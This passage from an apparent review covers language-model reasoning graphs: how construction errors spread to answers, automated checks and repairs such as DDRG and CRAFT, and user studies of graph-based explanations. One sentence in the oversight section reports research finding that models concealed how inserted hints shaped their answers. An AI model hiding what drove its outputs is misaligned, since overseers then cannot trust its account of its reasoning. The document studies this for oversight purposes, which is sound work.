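A likely reason is that the graph has nearly seven links for every concept, so the program can usually take another route when one link disappears. Deleting a concept removes all its links, so the program can't check claims about it. A false link can create a new shortest path, which the program will then use even though the longer, correct path is still there. A small intermediate graph has few spare links. In the family puzzle, losing any of the three triples breaks the only path from Ana to Dev.

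Adding links can repair a broken path. Gao and Metaxas (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, noticed that graphs built from an article about butterflies had separate nodes for "butterfly", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies", often with no link between them. Their search temporarily connects nodes whose names have similar meanings, and a language model chooses among the facts found this way. These connections raised the share of exactly right answers from 32% to 44% on MuSiQue, from 57% to 63% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and from 53% to 58% on HotpotQA.

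Each connection lasts for only one question because many would be false as permanent facts. A permanent connection equating "butterflies" with "female butterflies", for example, would imply that all butterflies lay eggs.

### One mistake under different conditions

Whether a mistake made in building the graph changes the answer depends largely on five conditions: where the mistake is, whether other paths lead to the answer, whether the model can still see the original text, how strictly the answer must follow the graph, and how many reasoning steps the question requires. The table applies these conditions to the family puzzle when the graph wrongly lists Carla as Dev's full sister instead of his mother.

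| Condition | Version of the puzzle | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The question asks what Ana is to Carla | "Mother", which is right |
| Alternative path | The graph also lists Dev as Ana's grandchild | "Mother" by one path, "grandmother" by the other |
| Access to the text | The model rereads the story before answering | "Grandmother", if it notices the mistake |
| Strict use | A program follows the graph's only path | "Mother", every time |
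| Depth | Dev has a daughter, and the question asks what Ana is to her | "Grandmother" instead of "great-grandmother" |

Position, alternative paths and depth affect *s*, the chance that the answer path is intact. These three factors depend mostly on the question and the text, although a model can write down a second path if the text contains one. Access to the text and strictness affect *b*, and the system's designer can choose both. However, the editing tests showed that telling a model to follow the graph does not guarantee that it will follow it strictly.

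The original text can prevent a wrong answer only if it contains the fact in question. It doesn't help with a fact that came only from a tool, such as the birthplace of the sculptor Hasselriis.

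## Checking and repairing the graph before answering

One false triple can spoil an answer, so it helps to look for mistakes before answering. An ordinary program can run some checks with almost no computation, while others take many extra model calls or a search. The table lists five checks, ordered roughly from least to most work.

| Check | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Loops, links to missing nodes, steps that lead nowhere | False statements in a well-formed graph |
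| Agreement with the source text | Invented, reversed and wrong links | Omitted facts, unless the checker also goes through the text |
| Each step against its premises | Invalid steps, and the steps that rest on them | False starting facts, relevant facts that no step uses |
| Agreement across several graphs | Mistakes in only some of the graphs | Mistakes in all of them |
| Outside evidence | False or missing facts about the world | Facts that exist only in the question |

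Suppose the graph of the family puzzle again lists Carla as Dev's full sister instead of his mother. The triple is well formed, but comparing it with the story exposes the mistake. Checking the later step "Ana is Dev's mother" against its premises doesn't expose it, because the step follows from them. Comparing several graphs helps only if the model read the sentence correctly when writing some of the others, and a web search can't help because the family is invented.

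### Form and agreement with the text

A program can check that every link joins two existing nodes, that a reasoning graph has no loops, and that every step leads to the final question. The last check would have caught the small models' disconnected graphs in the MuSiQue tests. A program can also redo any arithmetic. It can't detect a shortcut, because a graph that skips a step can still have a valid form.

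If each triple comes with a quotation, a program can also confirm that the quoted words are in the text, but a person or a model still has to judge whether they support the triple. Finding omissions requires going through the text sentence by sentence and checking whether each fact is in the graph.

### Merging duplicates and filtering doubtful triples

Graphs built from long documents often contain split entities and false triples. In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) cleaned such graphs by merging duplicate entities and deleting unreliable triples. Software compared the entities' descriptions and combined the most similar entities, with a threshold that reduced the total number by 40%. A language model scored each triple for reliability, and software deleted those that scored below 0.2.

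The model scored each triple without access to the passage it came from, so it could reject an absurd triple but not a plausible misreading, such as (Carla, full sister of, Dev).

Zheng and colleagues tested four systems that search a graph for evidence, each on four document collections. A language model compared the answers from the original and cleaned graphs. It rated the answers from the cleaned graphs better overall in 50 to 58% of comparisons, where 50% means no difference. This gain is small, and merging contributed more to it than filtering did. The comparisons did not test whether the answers were correct.

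On two of the collections, merging as many as 70% of the entities did no measurable harm. Merging is much riskier in an intermediate graph for one question. The family puzzle has only four people, so a fixed target such as 40% would force false merges, like putting Ben and Dev in one node.

### Checking each step against its premises

For reasoning graphs, Mukherjee and colleagues check each step of a finished solution against its premises alone. A problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, illustrates this. Thirty bees leave a hive, 15 return, and another 60 leave. How many return when all the bees still outside come back? The answer is 75, but suppose a model makes a mistake when subtracting 15 from 30.

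| Step | Claim | Premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 bees leave and 15 return | the problem | Correct |
| 2 | 30 − 15 = 25 bees are outside | step 1 | Wrong in itself |
| 3 | Another 60 leave | the problem | Correct |
| 4 | 25 + 60 = 85 bees are outside | steps 2 and 3 | Sound, but rests on step 2 |
| 5 | All of them come back, so 85 return | step 4 | Sound, but rests on step 4 |

A language model first finds the premises of each step. It then checks the step's calculation on its own and its logic against only those premises. A program then follows the links between steps and marks any step that is sound in itself but depends on a faulty one as an accumulation error. In the example, only step 2 needs repair. Once that step is corrected to 15, the same reasoning in steps 4 and 5 gives 75.

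Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often two stronger models correctly classified the steps of GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole solution | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong in itself | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
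| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The largest gain is on accumulation errors, and much of it probably comes from the program, which only has to follow a link to find that a valid step depends on a faulty one. A model that reads the whole solution has to recognise this itself. Both models found about 90% or more of the premises, and supplying the reference premises made little difference, so finding them was not the main obstacle.

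However, checking steps against only their premises causes more false alarms. On correct solutions to the harder MATH problems, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 96% of the steps when it was given the whole solution but 78% when it was given only the premises. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 91% to 51%, and the model's overall accuracy on MATH also fell. The reference labels came from a model, OpenAI's o1-preview. When two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they found problems with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

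This kind of check can also miss an omission. If the model leaves out the 15 bees that returned and writes 30 + 60 = 90, the sum still follows from the two premises it uses. The checker will catch the error only if it detects that a third fact is needed.

### Checking in order

*Graph of Verification*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, gives the checker more context so that it doesn't depend on a list of premises. For solutions in ordinary prose, each paragraph is a node. A model checks the paragraphs in order, is given all the paragraphs approved so far, and stops at the first fault. Fang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The table shows three cases that illustrate the range of results.

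| Model and problems | Correct solutions accepted, all at once | Correct solutions accepted, in order | First error found, all at once | First error found, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 66.3% | 89.1% | 36.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH | 95.6% | 89.1% | 33.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, OlympiadBench | 90.0% | 64.6% | 30.9% | 57.0% |

Checking in order found more of the errors in all three cases, but Llama 3.3 70B also rejected over a third of the correct olympiad solutions. For Qwen2.5-32B on MATH, the premise-only method accepted 86.9% of correct solutions and found 53.9% of first errors, both slightly lower than with checking in order. Fang and colleagues took those figures from a public reply by Mukherjee's group because the code was not yet available.

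A false alarm becomes more likely as a solution gets longer. If a checker wrongly rejects each correct step with probability 2%, independently of the others, it will approve a correct 15-step solution with probability 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74. Checking larger blocks leaves fewer chances for a false alarm, but makes an error within a block easier to miss.

Fang and colleagues also used a task whose links are known exactly. Each solution starts with a row of numbers and repeatedly adds neighbouring pairs until one number remains, which takes 28 additions for a row of eight. Half of the solutions contained one sum with a wrong digit. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines accepting correct solutions with locating errors, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it read the whole solution at once and 98.1 when it checked each sum separately. An ordinary program could check these sums perfectly, but the result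 shows that a model can miss a simple mistake in a long solution.

### Finding where several solutions disagree

The forgotten bees are easier to notice when another solution includes them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, use this idea in a method called DDRG:

1. A model writes three chains of thought, and the most common answer becomes the provisional answer. If all three differ, the earliest one wins.
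2. The same model turns each chain into a graph. Each node quotes a claim from the chain, and the links show which claims support others.
3. The model matches claims about the same thing across the graphs and lists the conflicts.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, examines up to three conflicts. It works out the disputed fact for itself, without being told the candidate answers or the result of the vote.
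5. If it refutes a claim on the path to the provisional answer, and the claims it supports all point to the same rival answer, the first model writes one new answer. Otherwise the provisional answer stands.

On the bee problem, the three chains gave 90, 15 and 75, so the provisional answer was 90. The chain that gave 90 had added 30 and 60, while the chain that gave 75 had calculated (30 − 15) + 60. The larger model rejected the claim that left out the returning bees, and the answer changed to 75.

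Liu, Chen and colleagues tested DDRG on 4,868 questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, logic and medicine. Their baselines included question-answering versions of Graph of Verification and Graph of Thoughts, which combines and refines several partial solutions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.1% | 50.8% |
| One chain of thought | 71.6% | 64.4% |
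| Graph of Thoughts | 69.7% | 64.9% |
| Graph of Verification | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| Vote over three chains | 72.1% | 66.2% |
| DDRG | 72.7% | 66.6% |

The vote is the fairest comparison because it uses the same three chains, and DDRG beat it by only 0.65 and 0.41 percentage points. With Qwen, DDRG corrected 63 wrong answers and spoiled 29 right ones. With Llama, it corrected 38 and spoiled seven. In one logic question that DDRG spoiled, two chains had correctly answered "false" and one "uncertain", but the larger model missed a contradiction and DDRG changed the answer to "uncertain".

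It is also unclear whether the graph helps. On a subset of 160 questions, the vote got 116 right and DDRG got 118. A version that replaced the graph's links with fixed rules got 117, and a version that kept the graph but didn't require the refuted claim to be on the answer path got 119. The larger model could account for much of the small gain.

### Building one solution from five

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, don't keep any of the original solutions. Their method, CRAFT, builds a *consensus reasoning graph* from the parts that several solutions share, then writes a new solution from it:

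1. A model writes five chains of thought. Software finds the words that recur across their steps and removes steps that contain unusually few of them.
2. The model turns each chain into a graph and states its confidence in each link.
3. Software merges the five graphs and removes links with too little support.
4. It breaks any loop at its weakest link and puts the steps in order, so that each one comes after its premises.
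5. The model writes the new solution one step at a time, following the merged graph.

In each graph, a link's weight is 0.7 times the model's confidence plus 0.3 times the word overlap between the two steps. Software adds up the link's weights across the five graphs, divides by five, and keeps the link if the result is at least 0.3. A link that occurs in only one graph can score at most 0.2, so the software always drops it, even if it is the only correct one. A link with a weight of 0.7 in each graph where it occurs must appear in at least three of the five to be kept.

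Ling and colleagues compared CRAFT with twelve other methods, including voting, repeated self-correction and tree search. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of eight settings, and its lead over the next-best method was statistically significant in five of those seven. The table compares it with a vote over ten chains and with two reduced versions of CRAFT.

| Model and benchmark | Vote over ten chains | CRAFT, one chain | CRAFT, no graph | CRAFT, full |
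|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD (logic) | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, ProofWriter (logic) | 87.0% | 97.8% | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Omni-MATH | 48.8% | 48.8% | 45.3% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, OlympiadBench | 57.6% | 58.1% | 55.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD (logic) | 89.9% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ProofWriter (logic) | 61.0% | 85.4% | 83.6% | 87.4% |
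| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Omni-MATH | 55.1% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OlympiadBench | 63.8% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 75.6% |

These gains are much larger than DDRG's, but agreement between solutions explains only part of them. When CRAFT used a single chain, with no others to compare it to, its score fell by only about 2.4 points on average. Removing the graph lowered the score by about 4.3 points. The full method's scores differ by up to 3.3 points between these runs and the paper's main results, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

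In four of the eight settings, CRAFT also had a checking pass that the other methods lacked. On ProofWriter, the model tried to prove the statement again, and if the attempt contradicted the new solution, the conclusion could change. This may be why Gemini scored 85.4% there with a single chain, compared with 61.0% for the vote. CRAFT uses about 18 model calls per problem, compared with about ten for the vote.

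Ling and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee correctness. If most chains make the same mistake, CRAFT will keep it and may remove the correct step as an outlier.

### Going back during a search

Outside evidence can settle a dispute that the text cannot, as when a search corrected the name of the sculptor of Heine's memorial. But a search can also follow a wrong path. In *KG-Reasoner*, Wang and Yu (2026) trained models to detect this and backtrack while searching a large ready-made graph.

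One of Wang and Yu's questions asks which sea borders the country that uses the euro and shares a land border with Hungary. The model might first try Austria, which meets both conditions but has no coast. It can then call the search tool with a "backtrack" setting to return to the previous entity and choose another neighbour, such as Slovenia, which is on the Adriatic. If no neighbour looks suitable, it goes back another step. To teach this, Wang and Yu put mistakes into correct searches and trained the models on the mistakes together with their corrections.

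Backtracking raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points across two models and four benchmarks. With Qwen3-30B, for example, accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions rose from 75.3% to 78.1%. Letting the model search and reason in one continuous process, instead of in separate calls, raised accuracy more, by 7 to 13 points.

Going back helps when the model chooses the wrong link, but it doesn't help when the link itself is false. If the graph wrongly listed Romania as using the euro, the search would continue to the Black Sea, and nothing would prompt the model to go back. Wang and Yu note that missing and false links remain a problem for their method.

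### When the checker makes the same mistake

In most of these methods, a language model does at least part of the checking, often the same model that made the mistake. For instance, GPT-4o approved its own graph of Alice's family even though one link was apparently wrong.

Asking the same model again doesn't provide an independent check. The published results for DDRG imply that all three of Qwen2.5-7B's chains agreed on about 3,420 questions, and about 560 of those unanimous answers were wrong. These make up 43% of the questions the vote got wrong. DDRG can't correct any of them, because it changes an answer only when one of the chains supports a different answer. About 16% of Llama 3.1 8B's unanimous answers were wrong too.

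Giving a model the correct answer doesn't seem to help it find errors much either. Ling and colleagues asked four models to find the wrong steps in mathematics solutions, with and without the correct final answer in the prompt. In 11 of 12 comparisons, including the answer made no significant difference.

A different model may not share the mistake, but it can miss faults and raise false alarms. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026) gave five models 90 database queries for a graph about films. In 75 of the queries, they had planted faults such as reversed links, nonsensical relations and contradictory conditions.

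| Model | Planted faults flagged | False alarms on 15 correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reasoner (API) | 89% | 0 |
| o1-preview | 88% | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 5 |
| o3-mini | 77% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 68% | 7 |

Three of the models missed some of the reversed links, even though the prompt included an instruction to look for them. Fifteen correct queries are too few to rank the models by false alarms. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors but only 65% in solutions with natural ones. All five models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

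When most of the graph is correct, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. Suppose 24 of 1,000 triples are faulty, close to the rate in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, and that o1-preview's results on queries carried over to triples. The model would flag about 21 of the faulty triples and 65 of the correct ones. Three-quarters of its warnings would be false, so deleting every flagged triple would remove more correct triples than faulty ones.

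The same problem applies to repairing answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before the check, *r* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *p*)·*r* − *p*·*h*.

For DDRG with Qwen2.5-7B, *p* is 73%, *r* is 4.8% and *h* is 0.8%, which gives a gain of about 0.7 points across all questions. If *r* and *h* stayed the same, the gain would disappear once *p* reached about 86%. A better model would probably change both rates, but as *p* rises, *h* has to be smaller relative to *r* for checking to produce a gain.

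It therefore makes sense to run the program's checks on the whole graph and the more demanding checks only on the answer path, starting with the node with the lowest confidence. When a model proposes a repair, the system should keep the original triple and its source next to the new one so a person can compare them and undo a bad correction.

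## Whether people find more mistakes when they read a graph

A person who is shown a triple next to a proposed repair still has to recognise which is right. Whether graphs make reasoning easier to inspect therefore depends partly on the reader, and a few researchers have tested this with people. Their studies test how well people read graphs, but none used an intermediate graph, which the model writes before it answers. The graphs came from a finished solution, a finished reasoning trace or an answer already chosen.

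### Finding the wrong step in a maths solution

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 American undergraduates ten solutions each to school maths problems from GSM8K. Nine of the ten contained an error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a mix-up of units. Participants judged whether each solution was right and, if not, named the step where it went wrong. Each person saw one of four formats, chosen at random:

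- **Plain text:** an ordinary chain of thought.
- **Interactive text:** the same steps, with buttons to move through them one at a time.
- **Interactive code:** each step as a line of simple code, with a panel that tracks the variables.
- **Interactive graph:** the quantities in the problem as nodes, and the operations that connect them as links.

The three interactive formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. The plain text had none of these features.

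| Format | Right verdict | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The share of right verdicts is a poor measure of how well people find mistakes, because someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. Locating the wrong step is a better test, because people are much less likely to guess correctly among four to seven steps. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about whether a graph leads people to reject sound reasoning.

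### The graph or the interactivity

Readers of the interactive graph located the wrong step 19 percentage points more often than readers of plain text. Readers of interactive text, which had no graph, did so 13 points more often than readers of plain text, about six points below the graph readers. Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences among the interactive formats in how often readers reached the right verdict. For locating the wrong step, they compared each interactive format only with plain text.

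No group received a graph without the buttons, colours and summary, so the study can't isolate the graph's effect. The graph format also included a written explanation beneath the diagram, and readers may have relied on both.

The paper reports the same overall test result for verdicts, wrong steps and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is very unlikely to be correct for all three. The separate comparisons with plain text have their own statistics, and the clearest result among them is the graph's advantage in locating errors (p < 0.001).

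*ReTrace* (2025) gives another reason to think that layout matters more than links. It describes a tool for exploring the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers. Four experts tried an early version with nodes and links. One liked the arrows, but the others preferred a timeline or nested boxes with an obvious reading order. The researchers dropped the node-link diagram from their main study because its crossing links offered no advantage in dense traces.

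In that study, 18 participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the timeline or the boxes than with the raw text. They were no better with either format at judging whether the model's answer was right. Seventeen judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, so there was almost no room for improvement.

### The same argument as a graph and as text

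Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, made a fairer comparison by giving both groups the same well-organised content. Their 204 online participants worked on either verbal or visual problems, with explanations shown as either graphs or text. In one verbal problem, participants had to work out from a person's timetable when that person could have gone to the park. In the visual problems, they had to choose the missing panel that completed the pattern in a grid of shapes.

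GPT-5.4 received each question with an answer and wrote an *argument map*, a reasoning graph whose links show whether one claim supports another or counts against it. The graph therefore came after the answer. Each node held only a few words, often as a triple, but participants could hover over it to read the full sentence. They could also fold branches away. The text version presented the same sentences in bullet points under headings.

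For each of 15 questions, participants gave a first answer, read the explanation, and then gave a final answer. Five of the explanations defended a wrong answer. The table shows how the results with graphs differed from those with text, in percentage points.

| What participants did | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | −14.4 | No clear difference |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
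| Rejected a right answer | No clear difference | +18.6 |
| Accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one | No clear difference | −16.5 |

On verbal problems, the graph helped people accept fewer wrong answers and correct more of them. The effect was larger on hard questions, where acceptance of wrong answers fell by 19.9 points and corrections rose by 18.2 points. The overall match between trust and correctness (last row of the table) rose by 5.7 points on these hard questions, but chance could explain this (p = 0.064).

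The graph made no clear difference on easy verbal questions. But each participant saw only one easy question with a wrong explanation, so this is weak evidence that graphs help only with hard problems.

On visual problems, the graph hurt people's performance at both levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues argue that it described the shapes abstractly, so readers had to remember the picture while working through claims about it. They also suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding, since people spent 28.2 seconds per question with the graph and 36.7 with text. If so, people should have accepted more wrong answers, but the clearest change was that they rejected more right ones. They may have been unable to check the graph against the picture and kept their own first answers.

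The visual result applies to this kind of argument map. An explanation drawn directly on the shapes might work much better, and several participants asked for one. The verbal result is more relevant here because most of the questions researchers use to test intermediate graphs are verbal. However, only the graph had folding and hovering, so its links may not account for all of the benefit in the verbal result.

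The effect also depended on how much people had said beforehand that they enjoy difficult thinking. Reading a graph instead of text reduced acceptance of wrong answers more among those who enjoy such thinking, but it also made them reject more right answers. The graph seems to have made these readers more suspicious in general as well as better at finding mistakes.

### Preferring the less useful format

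Each participant in the Graphionale study saw only one format and rated it on seven-point scales. On verbal problems, where the graph helped, graph readers rated their format 0.76 points lower for satisfaction and 0.72 lower for usability than text readers rated theirs. On visual problems, where the graph did harm, graph readers rated their format 0.74 points higher for satisfaction and 0.68 higher for helpfulness. Readers found the graph more demanding on both kinds of problem.

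Readers may have rated the graph lower on verbal problems partly because it exposed errors. Almost 23% of those who read graphs for verbal problems linked their confidence in the design to the accuracy of the AI's reasoning, compared with 6% for visual problems. One wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." A developer who chose the format that users found more satisfying would have picked the worse one for both kinds of problem.

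Other studies also found that people can like an explanation without using it well. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, cite one in which people's opinions improved but their performance didn't. In another, highlighting parts of a chain of thought helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive. Zhou and colleagues used similar highlighting in their interactive formats, but people in their study found more errors when they had it.

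### Tidy graphs with false evidence

Before testing readers, Wang and colleagues had two people check 180 generated graphs, 120 for right answers and 60 for wrong ones. Only five had structural faults, in each case too many links. But of the 60 graphs for wrong answers, 26 (43%) contained false or invented evidence, 30 contained wrong conclusions drawn from valid evidence, and ten left out a critical condition.

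A well-formed graph is therefore poor evidence that its contents are true. The graphs for right answers almost never had these three faults, so a reader who found one of them had good reason to doubt the answer. But fifteen of those 120 graphs included unnecessary steps, and ten contained claims about small visual details that nobody could reliably check from the image.

The researchers picked the wrong answers at random and asked GPT-5.4 to justify them. A model that reaches a wrong answer by itself may give a more plausible explanation, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. The five misleading explanations in the reader study were produced the same way, so the benefit on verbal problems might be smaller when the errors are a model's own.

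### Diagnosing long reasoning traces

The maths solutions had no more than seven steps, but reasoning models often write over a hundred. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag to help people find errors in these long traces once the model has finished. The tool splits a trace into sentences and has a language model find the premises of each sentence that can be checked. It then checks facts with web searches and logic with a solver. Suspect steps appear in red, with red links to the later steps that depend on them.

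One user, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI, examined a calculation with 97 steps. The tool marked the final answer as depending on an earlier error. She followed the red links back to a step where the model had borrowed one from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit.

Another user examined a question about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model had said "but I'm not sure" when it recalled some statistics, yet in later steps it treated them as established facts. The links made it easier to see that no new evidence had appeared in between.

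Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on these two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. No comparison group read plain text, and the paper reports ratings instead of how many errors people found. Ratings matched performance badly in the Graphionale study, so these scores are weak evidence that the tool helps people find errors.

Chen and colleagues tested the automatic warnings on 13 traces in which people had labelled the errors. On average, the tool flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt flagged 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct.

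About 44% of ReasonDiag's false alarms arose because it misjudged an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it. The links between steps can therefore spread a checker's mistakes as well as the model's. But a reader can also use the links to trace a cluster of warnings back to one wrongly flagged step, and then dismiss most of the cluster.

This becomes harder as the number of links grows. One participant complained that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Another said that finding the root cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning, even when the tool had made the error visible.

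### Using these graphs for oversight

A person overseeing a model needs to know whether a fault in the graph affected the answer. A graph drawn afterwards can't show this. Conklin and North warn that a link in such a graph is an interpretation of the model's text and does not prove that one step caused another inside the model. The model's own account may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into models' reasoning reliably changed their answers, but the models systematically concealed this influence.

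The software that draws the graph can also make mistakes. If a link looks wrong, the reader has to find out whether the model reasoned badly or the software misread the model's text. ReasonDiag lets the reader check this by keeping the original text next to the diagram and highlighting the sentence each node came from.

Even a graph extracted after a model has answered can show that a correct verdict rests on unexpected reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) extracted graphs from models' explanations of why 84 scientific claims misrepresent the studies they cite. Given the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 correctly rejected the claims about 75% of the time, but its reasoning matched the human expert's for only 32% of the claims. Much of the reasoning that didn't match was still valid, so an overseer shouldn't treat every difference from an expert's argument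 as a mistake. The study did not test whether human readers can tell valid alternatives from mistakes.

A person could correct a mistake in an intermediate graph before the model answers, though the model may ignore the correction unless a program computes the answer from the graph. None of these studies tested such corrections. A good test would give people graphs and equally well-organised text, include similar numbers of right and wrong cases, and count how many final answers their corrections fix or spoil.

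Conklin and North are working on a study that covers part of this question. They plan to compare ordinary chat, chat that shows the model's raw reasoning, and a workspace that includes a graph of that reasoning. They will measure how often people accept wrong advice separately from how often they reject right advice. They also plan to have people revise an early assumption that later answers have reused, with and without links showing where it was used. The graphs will again be made from finished reasoning, but the model will use people's corrections in its next answers.
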